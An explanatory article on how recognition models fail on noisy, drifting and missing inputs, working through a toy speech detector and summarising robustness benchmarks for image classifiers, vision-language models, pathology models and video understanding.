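# How speech, image and video recognition fails on noisy, drifting and missing data, and how it is kept reliable

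## What are noisy, drifting and missing data, and why do they cause errors?

A recognition model is a computer program trained on examples to turn a signal into a description of it. Speech recognisers turn sound into text. Image classifiers give a picture a label such as "cat", and object detectors mark objects such as cars and pedestrians in a photograph or video frame. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists uses of computer vision that include border control, driving, medical imaging and factory inspection. In any of these uses, the input can be of worse quality than anything in the training examples, and a model with excellent test results may then make many mistakes.

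Input data can be bad in three broad ways. It can be noisy, as when a kettle boils during a spoken command, a photograph taken at dusk is grainy, or a video shot from a moving car is blurred. It can drift, which means it changes over time so that it differs from the data the model was trained on. This happens when a speaker with an unfamiliar accent joins the household, a manufacturer redesigns a package, or a traffic camera's lens wears and its footage becomes hazier. Or part of it can be missing, as when a telephone line drops half a second of speech, a thumb covers the corner of a photograph, or a network loses frames from a video call.

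### What a model learns

A recognition model estimates p(y|x), the probability that each possible answer y is correct given the input x. Engineers train the model on pairs of inputs and correct answers, adjusting its internal numbers until its average penalty for wrong answers on those pairs is small. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that this average stands in for the one that matters, which is the average penalty over the whole population from which the pairs came. The substitution is sound while the inputs in use come from the same population. Statisticians describe a population by its distribution, p(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of input and answer. Any difference between the distribution in training and the distribution in use is a distribution shift.

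In a toy example, a device must decide every second whether someone in a room is speaking, and the room is silent half the time. The device reduces the microphone's signal to one score, which averages +1 during speech and −1 during silence. The scores follow a bell curve around each average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.5. The device reports speech whenever the score is above 0. The error rate is 2.3%, because that is the share of a bell curve that lies at least two standard deviations from the average on the wrong side.

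Here p(y|x) can be calculated exactly by comparing the heights of the two bell curves at a score x, which gives p(speech|x) = 1/(1 + e^(−8x)). This probability is 50% at a score of 0 and 98% at a score of 0.5. No rule that uses only this score can have an error rate below 2.3%, so any error above that is caused by bad input.

### Noise and other corruption

"Noise" is often used loosely for any disturbance. A more exact term is corruption, which means a change to the input that doesn't change the right answer. For example, a blurred photo of a cat should still be recognised as a cat. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines fifteen image corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), each at five levels of severity. Most have ordinary causes. Bit errors scatter coloured specks over a picture,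 a fast-moving camera blurs it, frost forms on the lens, and compression leaves artefacts. Wang and colleagues trace the grain in low-light photographs to the sensor, where light particles arrive at random and the amplifier fluctuates, both of which disturb the reading.

Severity is a setting in the program that produces the corruption, and its levels are not comparable between types of corruption. Fog and altered brightness, both at severity 3, may not be equally hard for a recognition system. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that fog hides an object more often than a change in brightness does.

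For sound the usual measure of strength is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers express it in decibels (dB):

SNR in dB = 10 × log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, speech has 100 times the power of the noise. At 10 dB it has ten times the power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. For *Listening efficiency in adult cochlear-implant users compared with normally-hearing controls* (2023), Perea Pérez, Hartley and colleagues took realistic test levels from field studies of older adults with mild to moderate hearing loss. The ratio was about 20 dB in very quiet situations, and the median across homes, other indoor places and outdoors was 10 dB. Noisy conversation averaged about 4 dB, where speech still has two and a half times the power of the noise. A test at 0 dB is therefore noisier than an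 ordinary noisy conversation for that group.

The ratio of speech level to background level does not measure echo, which smears speech with delayed copies of itself. Perea Pérez and colleagues also added the echo of a real café to their sentences, and it took about 1.4 seconds to die away.

In the toy example, the two averages, +1 and −1, are the signal, which has a power of 1. If interference pushes each score up or down at random with a standard deviation of 1, its power is also 1, so the SNR is 0 dB. The interference is independent of the original scatter, so their variances add, and the total standard deviation becomes √(0.25 + 1), or 1.12. The averages are then only 0.89 standard deviations from the threshold, and the error rate rises from 2.3% to about 19%. At 10 dB it would be 4.5%, and at 20 dB 2.5%, almost the same as with no interference. The error rate therefore rises by only two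 percentage points when the SNR falls from 20 to 10 dB, but by fourteen when it falls from 10 to 0 dB.

Moving the threshold does not help, because 0 is still the best threshold. The noise has destroyed information that no later step can recover from the score. It also makes a device overconfident if the device keeps using the formula for clean signals. A score of 0.5 meant a 98% probability of speech in a clean signal, but at 0 dB the probability is only 69%, and the device will still report 98%.

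A transcript can be partly right, so speech researchers count errors by the word. The word error rate (WER) is the number of words the recogniser substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "do not take the white pill" and the transcript reads "do take a white pill today", the recogniser has deleted "not", substituted "a" for "the" and inserted "today". Three errors over six spoken words give a WER of 50%. WER weights every word equally, so dropping only "not" would give a WER of 17%, even though it reverses the instruction. Insertions can push WER above 100%. When nobody spoke, WER is undefined because the divisor is zero, so it can't measure hallucination (fluent text that nobody said) in a transcript of silence.

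Nobody intends this kind of degradation, so Hendrycks and Dietterich measure average accuracy over corruptions, weighted roughly by how often they occur. In a deliberate attack, someone searches for the small change that most harms one particular model, so the relevant measure is worst-case accuracy.

### Conditions that change over time

A distribution of inputs and answers can be split in two ways:

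p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

We can model data by drawing an input x and then its answer y, or by drawing the answer first and then a matching input. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) uses the second approach together with Bayes' rule, p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x). The named kinds of shift are changes in particular terms in this equation.

In covariate shift, the input distribution p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable.) *CaDrift* (2026) gives the example of a car, which remains a car whatever the weather. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a model that is trained to recognize cats and dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. The correct label for each input hasn't changed, but the model can still make errors because it has only an estimate of p(y|x). Training tested that estimate only around the training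 inputs, which did not include cartoons.

In label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same, meaning that the classes become more or less common but each looks as it did before. If the toy device is moved from the meeting room to a library where people speak one second in ten, its error rate remains 2.3%, because it misclassifies speech and silence at the same rate. But only 83% of the seconds it reports as speech are now speech, down from 98%. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) warns that scores such as accuracy and precision can move with the class balance while the classifier is unchanged, and can set off a false alarm about drift. It also counts a change in class balance among the shifts that leave the decision boundary valid. The old boundary is still usable in the library, but it is no longer the best, because by Bayes' rule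 rarer speech needs stronger evidence. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.27 would cut the error rate to 1.2%.

Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), so that the same input calls for a different answer. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy pattern in chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any change in p(x, y), and calls a change in p(y|x) "real drift" and a change in p(x) "virtual drift". The narrow definition is more useful for choosing a remedy, because a model whose answers have become wrong needs new labels, not just more inputs.

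Real cases don't always fit neatly into these categories. Suppose an air conditioner starts up in the toy room and adds 0.5 to every score. The average score moves to −0.5 for silence and +1.5 for speech, which are one and three standard deviations from the threshold. The device now mistakes 16% of silent seconds for speech and misses almost no speech, so its overall error rate is about 8%. Raising the threshold to 0.5 brings the error rate back to 2.3%, so this damage is fully reversible, unlike the damage from random interference.

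The air conditioner's hum can reasonably be classed as either a covariate shift or a concept shift, depending on how much the input x contains. Wang and colleagues class corruptions of this sort as covariate shift. That description suits the full recording, where the hum is audible, so a good enough model could pick it out and allow for it, and the right answer to each recording has not changed. In a single score, however, the hum is indistinguishable from a louder room. A score of 0.25 used to mean speech 88% of the time and now means silence 88% of the time. By the definitions in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, that is a concept shift, because the answer causes the input and p(x|y) has moved. Reducing an input to a few features can therefore turn a harmless covariate shift into a concept shift.

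Shifts also differ in how they unfold over time. Cerqueira and colleagues call a change abrupt when it happens at once, as when a technician swaps a camera. In gradual drift, old and new conditions alternate for a while, and the new ones become more and more frequent. In incremental drift, a single condition changes continuously, as with the worn traffic-camera lens. *CaDrift* adds recurrent drift, in which an old condition returns, such as night. A stream of inputs with any of these patterns is non-stationary.

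A change in p(x) can be detected from the inputs alone, but detecting a change in p(y|x) typically requires new correct labels. Dive into Deep Learning describes a hypothetical extreme case in which every cat is now labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". The pictures stay the same, so examining them could not reveal the change. Even when a change is visible in the inputs, its cause can be misidentified. The air conditioner raises the toy device's average score from 0 to 0.5, but so would a livelier meeting in which people spoke 75% of the time. If an engineer blamed the air conditioner for the livelier meeting's scores and moved the threshold to 0.5, the error rate would rise from 2.3% to 12%.

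### Missing data

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MissMAC-Bench*, distinguish gaps within one modality (one kind of input, such as audio or camera images) from the loss of a whole modality, which they regard as the harder problem. When half a second of audio is muted, the sound before and after it helps to fill the gap. But when the camera delivers nothing for an entire call, only the other modalities can compensate.

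A camera that films the speaker's lips can give the toy device a second score, also with averages of +1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and with scatter independent of the microphone's. The device adds the two scores and reports speech when the sum is above 0. The sum has averages of +2 and −2, but its standard deviation is only 0.71. An error now requires a deviation of 2.8 standard deviations, so the error rate falls to about 0.2%. If the camera then fails and the software detects the failure, the device can go back to using the microphone alone, and the error rate returns to 2.3%, about ten times the rate with both sensors.

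The cause of a gap matters too. Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025), in *ICYM2I*, explain the standard distinctions with a self-driving car that carries a video camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses:

- If the lidar fails by pure chance, its data are missing completely at random, and the moments that remain are a fair sample of all moments.
- If it fails in extreme weather and the video shows the weather, the data are "missing at random", a confusing phrase which means that the failure depends only on things the system has observed.
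- If it fails because of temperature, which the video cannot show, the data are missing not at random.

Whether data goes missing can depend on things the model doesn't observe, and for a recognition model the most important of these is the answer itself. Suppose people in the toy room tend to turn away from the camera when they talk, so that the camera's score is missing in 20% of speaking seconds and 5% of silent ones. A missing score is then four times as likely during speech as during silence, so when it is missing, the best threshold for the microphone alone drops from 0 to −0.17. The missing score is useful evidence of speech, but people's habits can change, and a model that has learned this pattern will make errors when they sit differently.

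Gaps also distort training and testing, because data sets often keep only complete records. Choi and colleagues showed this with a label computed from two equally informative random bits. They removed half of the second bit's values, with removal depending on the value of the first bit. They scored each bit by how well it ranked positive cases above negative ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bits scored 0.83 and 0.84 on all the data, but 0.66 and 0.93 on the complete records alone. An engineer relying on the complete records might therefore have discarded a sensor as good as the one kept. For the car, the discarded records would be the ones from extreme weather.

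In the cases so far, the device receives a signal when data is missing, as is usual in research papers. For example, *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) marks an absent modality with a null symbol, which a programmer can implement as a special token, a learned placeholder or a stream of zeros. A special token is safer than zeros because it cannot be mistaken for a measurement. *Deep Multimodal Learning with Missing Modality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes filling in for lost video frames by repeating an earlier one. The repeated frame, like zeros, can be mistaken for a new measurement.

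Suppose the toy camera freezes on an open mouth, so its score sticks at +1, but the device keeps adding the two scores. The sum is then above 0 whenever the microphone's score is above −1, which happens half the time during silence and practically always during speech. The error rate is about 25%, compared with 2.3% when the software detects the fault and ignores the camera. A check for impossible values would miss the fault because +1 is the most common score for a speaking face. The software can detect it only by noticing that the score has stopped varying.

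A camera that fails and reads 0 does no extra harm here because 0 happens to lie midway between the classes and favours neither. If the camera's scale is changed so that silence averages 1 and speech averages 3, and the rule is adjusted to match, a reading of 0 from a dead camera looks like strong evidence of silence. The device then misses nearly all speech, and its error rate is 49%, about the same as random guessing.

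The Mars helicopter Ingenuity met both kinds of loss. Engineers knew that extreme temperature cycles had disabled its inclinometer, a tilt sensor, and Wu and colleagues report that a software patch changed how the navigation program started up. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the chief pilot Håvard Grip, describes the other kind, which occurred on the sixth flight, in May 2021. The helicopter steered by comparing where features of the ground should appear in each camera image with where they did appear, 30 times a second. About 54 seconds into the flight, a single image went missing, and every later image carried the wrong time. The navigation program kept correcting for errors that did not exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees. It still landed within about five metres of its target. NASA credits the wide margins of the flight controls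 and an earlier decision to have the program ignore the camera during the last part of the descent, which stopped the swinging.

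## How much do image and video models lose on degraded pictures?

Researchers measure how much degradation harms a recognition model by taking pictures with known labels, damaging them with a program, and comparing the model's error rate before and after. The loss depends heavily on the kind of damage. It also depends on how the researchers define loss, and the same models can rank in opposite orders under two reasonable definitions.

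### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

ImageNet-C was the standard test for several years. Hendrycks and Dietterich built it in 2019 from the validation pictures of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They applied their fifteen corruptions at five severities, making 75 damaged versions of every picture. They asked other researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test was meant to show how a model handles damage it did not see in training.

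Their summary score compares each model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each type of corruption they calculate

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities)

Dividing a model's error by AlexNet's puts easy and hard corruptions on a common scale. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over the fifteen corruption types. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower scores are better.

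Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of pictures as simulated fog thickens from severity 1 to 5, and a newer model misclassifies 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% and 80%. The sums are 350 and 280, so the newer model's corruption error for fog is 280 ÷ 350, or 80%. Its mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this figure and the corruption errors for the other fourteen corruptions.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which first subtracts each model's error rate on clean pictures. That rate is 43.5% for AlexNet and 23.9% for ResNet-50, a widely used classifier from 2015. If the newer model in the example has ResNet-50's clean error rate, fog adds a total of 160.5 percentage points to its error rates over the five severities, compared with 132.5 for AlexNet. Its relative corruption error is the ratio of the two, 121%. Fog therefore raises its error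 rate more than AlexNet's, although it still makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet does.

Among the real models, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%, with corruption errors ranging from 57% for altered brightness to 89% for frosted-glass blur. But its relative score was no better than AlexNet's. The paper's predecessor, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), called supposedly superhuman classifiers "decidedly subhuman" and concluded that the newer networks did better on damaged pictures mainly because they did better on all pictures.

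Someone choosing a camera system for a foggy road should care about total errors in fog, which mCE measures. The relative score is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether networks have become less sensitive to fog. Much of the later disagreement over whether larger models are more robust is about which of these scores to use.

### Distortions that web images do not contain

ImageNet-C tested models on unfamiliar damage as long as they were trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. Many current models are instead trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. A model trained on such a collection may score well on ImageNet-C simply because its training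 included those corruptions, which are therefore no longer out-of-distribution (OOD).

Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions that are very rare even on the web. They took photographs from ImageNet, sorted them into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair, and kept 273 per class. Applying each distortion at five strengths gives more than 130,000 test images. At the highest strength, either people or a standard vision model does no better than chance (one in sixteen, about 6%). The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths, for people and for EVA-G, the highest-scoring model they list.

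| Distortion | Change to the picture | Average person | Best person | EVA-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Tiles of other photographs, matched by average colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 |
| Glitched | Bands shifted sideways, colours out of register | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 |
| Vertical lines | The whole picture redrawn in short strokes | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 150 to 1,000 shapes laid on top | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
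| Stickers | 100 to 1,200 small patches of other photographs laid on top | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Strong light and dark squares in alternation | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 |
| Average | | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

To check that the distortions are unusual, Li and colleagues calculated the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are by comparing the average and spread of their features in a neural network. The FID between LAION's images and ImageNet-C was about 40, compared with about 70 for LAION-C. The scores of the 58 models they tested also differed much more on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, where most of the newer models had similar, high scores.

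A test can also be difficult because the distortion has destroyed the information needed to answer. To check for this, a large vision transformer (a network that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to each other) was trained on more than 336,000 pictures with these same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers, and it reached at least 89.8% on each of the other four. Most of the pictures therefore still contain enough information to identify the class. These scores don't measure robustness, because the model had already trained on the same distortions.

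For the human comparison, 19 students in a dark booth viewed each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Each student completed 600 trials after practising on other distortions. Each worked on two of the six distortions, so only about six people saw any one of them, and the "best person" in the table is the best of that small group.

On average, EVA-G beat the best people by 12 points. Two general models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, above the average person but below the best. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9%. In the late 2010s, by contrast, people did far better than any model on distorted pictures.

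Most of the models' lead over people comes from the shapes, the stickers and the checkerboard. On mosaics and glitched images, the best people matched the best models or did slightly better, and they beat every model when the vertical lines were at their strongest. At the highest strengths, the shapes and stickers cover more than 90% of the object, so Li and colleagues think a model that still names it is probably using the background. They also found that people and models tend to fail on different pictures. On a scale where 0 means that two observers share errors no more often than chance and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, agreement between people and models was about 0.15 to 0.45.

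LAION-C is good evidence that the best classifiers can name the main object in a picture despite damage that nobody trained them on. It is much weaker evidence of how models handle rain on a lens or a failing sensor. None of its six distortions resembles weather, and every picture contains one of 16 kinds of object, whereas a car's vision system has to detect a pedestrian who may or may not be there. Water in the background can also help a classifier guess "boat", but the background of a street does not show where someone is standing.

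ImageNet-C still measures how well web-trained models handle blur, frost and compression, which is what the operator of an ordinary camera needs to know. It no longer tests how those models handle unfamiliar corruptions.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Many newer systems are vision-language models, which combine an image network with a language model and answer questions about a picture in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models from four families with publicly available weights: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. It altered the pictures in 49 ways. Forty-two of the alterations have three severities and seven, such as turning the picture upside down, have only one, which makes 133 settings. The main results cover the nine models that answer directly. The other two are "thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning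 first.

The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro. The MMBench questions are mostly about what is visible in the picture, while those in MMMU-Pro are professional-level questions in subjects from science to art. Saxena and colleagues also removed the pictures altogether, which lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, where the models can often answer from the text. MMMU-Pro is therefore a weak test of how well models handle degraded pictures.

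Averaged over all 133 settings, the nine models lost only about 1.7 to 3.5 points on MMBench, but a few of the individual losses were very large. The table shows the loss in percentage points for the Qwen and InternVL families.

| Alteration | Qwen3-VL, low severity | Qwen3-VL, high severity | InternVL3.5, low severity | InternVL3.5, high severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling (crude enlargement) | 2.3 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 30.6 |
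| Elastic distortion | 0.8 | 25.3 | 0.8 | 26.3 |
| Zoom blur | 0.6 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Pixelation | 0.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 13.0 |
| Shot noise (grain) | 0.6 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.4 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 7.0 | 4.1 | 9.8 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Heavy JPEG compression did almost no harm, which fits Li and colleagues' account of web training, since compressed pictures are very common online. Upsampling was the worst alteration on MMBench for every model, lowering scores by up to 33.9 points. Saxena and colleagues suggest that stretching or resampling an image disturbs the small patches from which these models build their features, whereas noise and changes in brightness leave the patches in place. They did not test this directly. If they are right, the software that resizes pictures before recognition could do more damage than a poor camera.

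Turning pictures upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, inverting their colours by 10.1, and mirroring them by 6.9. These figures probably overstate the models' weakness, because mirroring swaps left and right and inverting colours turns black into white, which makes the recorded answers to some questions wrong. A change that alters the correct answer isn't a corruption by the usual definition.

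Frosted-glass blur did the most harm at its mildest setting. The severity scale may partly explain this. The effect displaces pixels and smooths the picture, but the three settings differ only in the amount of smoothing, and more smoothing might partly hide the displacement. However, such reversals were common. The loss did not grow steadily with severity in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro.

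Many of the smaller reversals on MMMU-Pro could be due to chance in the selection of questions. Mild corruption changed about 4% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. With 532 questions, that implies a standard error of about 0.9 points for the loss. Saxena and colleagues argue that chance cannot explain the reversals, because their program produces exactly the same damaged picture each time, but this does not remove the chance in which questions were selected.

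Larger models do better on some measures but not others. Saxena and colleagues adapted mCE to their test, using Gemma 3 as the reference model instead of AlexNet. On MMBench, the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) had an mCE of 77.5%, and the one with 30 billion had 62.9%, so the larger model made fewer mistakes in total. But severe failures were equally common in both models, which each lost more than a tenth of their clean accuracy in 3.8% of settings. For a tenfold increase in size, the average loss on MMBench shrank by 0.4 points in the Qwen family and 1.4 in the InternVL family, while Qwen's average loss on MMMU-Pro grew by 3 points. These trends are rough because each family had only two or three models.

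Losses on MMMU-Pro grew with model size because larger models had gained more from seeing the pictures (17 points for the largest Qwen model and 7 for the smallest). Reasoning had a similar effect. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 35.2% of the questions correctly when it replied directly, and its thinking version answered 50% correctly. Strong upsampling took about 9 points from the direct version and 23 from the thinking version, which left both at around 26% or 27%, so reasoning gave almost no advantage on the degraded pictures.

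A smaller comparison only weakly supports the same conclusion about size. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, blurred 100 pictures that a 7-billion-parameter model and a half-billion-parameter model had both answered correctly. Each model lost 3 points, but the two differed in design and numerical precision as well as size.

*BRUCE* (2026) tests models, including newer commercial ones such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, on corrupted scientific images. It reports that good results on clean images do not guarantee robustness, and that an InternVL model withstood corruption better than a much larger Qwen model. Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on clean multiple-choice chemistry questions. *BRUCE* attributes this to the questions' difficulty, but random guessing would get some right, so a problem with how the answers were formatted or scored seems more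 likely.

### Losses inside the model, and in medical images

Many applications share a general-purpose image model, often called a foundation model. It turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the content, and a small additional program uses the embedding for a particular task. If damage to the picture changes the embedding, results may get worse on every task that uses it. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this change in four versions of OpenAI's CLIP and two of Meta's DINOv2. These models date from 2021 and 2023, but developers still build on them.

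Liu and colleagues scaled all embeddings to length 1. For each picture they made several versions, for example with different amounts of JPEG compression, and found the smallest ball containing their embeddings. The radius is 0 if the damage doesn't change the embedding and 1 if it scatters the embeddings evenly in all directions. For JPEG compression, the average radius was 0.038 for a DINOv2 model and 0.084 for a CLIP model of the same size and architecture. For defocus blur, it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP, so neither way of training was more stable against every kind of damage.

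The radius is useful because accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. Without any training on the ImageNet classes, the largest CLIP vision transformer in the study correctly classified 68.4% of clean ImageNet pictures by choosing the class description nearest to each picture's embedding. Averaged over a range of strengths, its accuracy fell by 9.4 points with frosted-glass blur, 8.3 with defocus blur and 3.3 with JPEG compression. A DINOv2 model with a classifier trained on top started at 86.6% and lost 3.7, 4.4 and 2.0 points, in the same order. On photographs of food, frost reduced accuracy the most, by 12.7 points for CLIP and 9.1 for DINOv2.

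Model size again had no consistent effect. Larger CLIP models were mostly less stable than smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one. Vision transformers were more stable than ResNets of similar size in every comparison.

The pattern of harmful corruptions is different in medical images. Pathologists examine thin, stained slices of tissue, and hospitals use different stains and scanners. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) tested twelve foundation models for such images and two ResNets on four data sets, with eleven kinds of alteration. It scored how well each model ranked diseased samples above healthy ones (0.5 is again guessing) and averaged the scores over increasing amounts of alteration.

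Noise, altered brightness and JPEG compression did the most harm, with average scores of about 0.4 to 0.6. Changes in stain and colour gave scores of about 0.6 to 0.75. Blur, rotation, cropping and zoom did little harm, with scores of about 0.8 to 1.0. This ranking is nearly the opposite of the one in VLM-RobustBench, where compression was harmless and geometric changes were very harmful. Rotation may matter so little here because a slice of tissue has no natural top or bottom.

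The two studies also measure different things. For each picture, Yajnik and colleagues' program searched for the most damaging alteration within a given limit, so their scores are close to the worst case, not the average loss from ordinary compression. A score can fall below 0.5 because an optimised alteration can push a model towards the wrong answer, whereas random noise alone would only make it guess.

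In a second experiment, Yajnik and colleagues left the images undamaged, grouped them by similarity, and tested each model on a group unlike those used to train its final classifier, as a rough imitation of a new hospital. Average scores were 0.02 lower on one data set and 0.23 lower on another than when the same images were divided at random. Larger models did better in both experiments, but only up to a point. Robustness to alterations stopped improving at around 300 to 600 million parameters, and models with more than a billion did no better.

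More training images do not seem to solve the problem either. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) tests how well models judge the similarity of tissue samples from different sources. Specialist models trained on more than 100 million image tiles did about as well as those trained on far fewer, and even the cheapest general-purpose models outperformed both. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports more success with fine-tuning, which raised one model's robustness index from 0.47 to 0.81.

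### What time adds to the problem

Anything that degrades a photograph can also degrade a video, but movement and transmission cause further problems in video. A camera takes a fraction of a second to record each frame, and anything that moves during that time leaves a streak. The streak hides detail, as it does in a photograph, and also blurs the object's position in each frame, which makes movement between frames harder to measure. *CAM-VFD* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated video that combines one network that analyses motion with two that analyse single frames. Of all the compression, noise and blur settings, strong motion blur reduced the detector's accuracy most, to 76.7% on one set of videos and 86.0% on another. The two single-frame networks made up for only part of the loss.

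To save space, video formats store a complete frame only now and then, and in between they store mainly the changes from other frames. If a bit flips or a packet is lost during transmission, the error can persist in every later frame built on the damaged one, until the next complete frame arrives. At 30 frames per second with a complete frame every two seconds, one error halfway through the interval can spoil 30 frames. Compression also degrades video that arrives without errors. *INFACT* (2026) re-encodes its test videos to about 15% of their original size to imitate what video-sharing sites do to clips.

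Frames can also go missing. If the software skips the gap, a moving object appears to jump. If it repeats the last frame, the object appears to stop, and a model may report that a moving car is stationary.

Neighbouring video frames are so alike that a model can often do without some of them, and many models use only a small sample anyway. A model that takes 32 frames from a one-minute clip takes one about every 1.9 seconds. A half-second fault then has roughly a one-in-four chance of affecting a sampled frame, and it can affect only one. But a pedestrian who is visible for half a second will be missing from the sample about three times out of four, even if the footage is perfect.

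Tests designed for photographs miss most of this. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) points out that researchers usually damage each frame separately, which neglects the relations between frames. In an early attempt to measure how steady predictions are over time, Hendrycks and Dietterich made short sequences in which a picture gradually tilts, brightens or blurs over more than 30 frames. They counted how often the predicted label changed from one frame to the next. If the label changes three times across the 30 steps of a 31-frame sequence, the flip probability is 3 ÷ 30, or 10%. A model with high average accuracy can still flip between labels, which matters to any program that acts on its output.

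### Measured losses on video

*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) is the most extensive recent test. It contains 10,841 clips of driving and daily life, damaged with twelve types of corruption. The driving clips have artificial rain, snow, darkness or fog. The daily-life clips have a wet lens, obstructed glass, too much or too little light, defocus, motion blur, a low bitrate or bit errors. Each damaged clip and its undamaged original come with the same three multiple-choice questions, which range from a basic judgement, such as whether the car stopped for a red light, to a task that combines several observations.

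All 23 models in this part of the study lost between 7.8 and 11.4 points of accuracy. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 lost the least, falling from about 88% to 80.3%. On the clips of daily life, its accuracy was lowest with obstructed glass (74.2%) and highest with bit errors (86.0%). It scored 84.1% with motion blur and 80.5% with a low bitrate. Covering part of the view thus seems to reduce accuracy more than blurring it, though the clips were not the same for each corruption.

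In these results too, whether larger models hold up better depends on the measure. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, lost 10.4 points and the largest, with 27 billion, lost 7.9, so size helped a little by that measure. But the smallest model's error rate rose by about a third, from 33.6% to 44.0%, while the largest model's rose by two thirds, from 11.8% to 19.7%. Someone used to the largest model's performance in good conditions would notice a sharper decline, though it would still make fewer than half as many errors as the smallest on the damaged clips.

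He and colleagues also collected 572 driving videos recorded in bad conditions, mostly real rain, snow, fog or darkness, and used them to test several recent general models. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 87.8% of the questions correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 86.4%, Kimi K3 (an open model) 85.4% and GPT-6 Luna 85.1%. The videos have no fine-weather versions, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error came from the conditions and how much from difficult questions.

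Models' ranking in artificial weather did not reliably predict their ranking in real weather. Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters beat Cosmos-Reason2 with 32 billion by 3.4 to 7.0 points in all four artificial conditions, but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in the corresponding real ones. He and colleagues acknowledge that the real videos also had different scenes and questions, so the weather may not be the whole reason for the reversal.

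Average scores can also hide weakness on the basic questions, which tend to matter more for safety. Kimi K3 beat Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on the real videos overall, by 85.4% to 83.2%, but scored lower on the basic questions, with 86.7% to Qwen's 89.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 rated all the questions' relevance to safety from 0 to 100, and the basic ones averaged 73, compared with 51.5 for the hardest.

*Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding* (2026) reports how an earlier generation of general models answered questions about video, both clean and under five corruptions, including motion blur, occlusion and low light. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 44.3% on clean footage to an average of 38.1% on corrupted footage, and GPT-4o from 37.4% to 32.2%. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 26.9% to 17.5% with 7 billion parameters, and from 33.4% to 26.5% with 72 billion. Occlusion was the most harmful corruption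 for all four. The questions were much harder than those in GRAPE-Bench, so the lower scores don't show how much models have improved, but the losses in points are of similar size.

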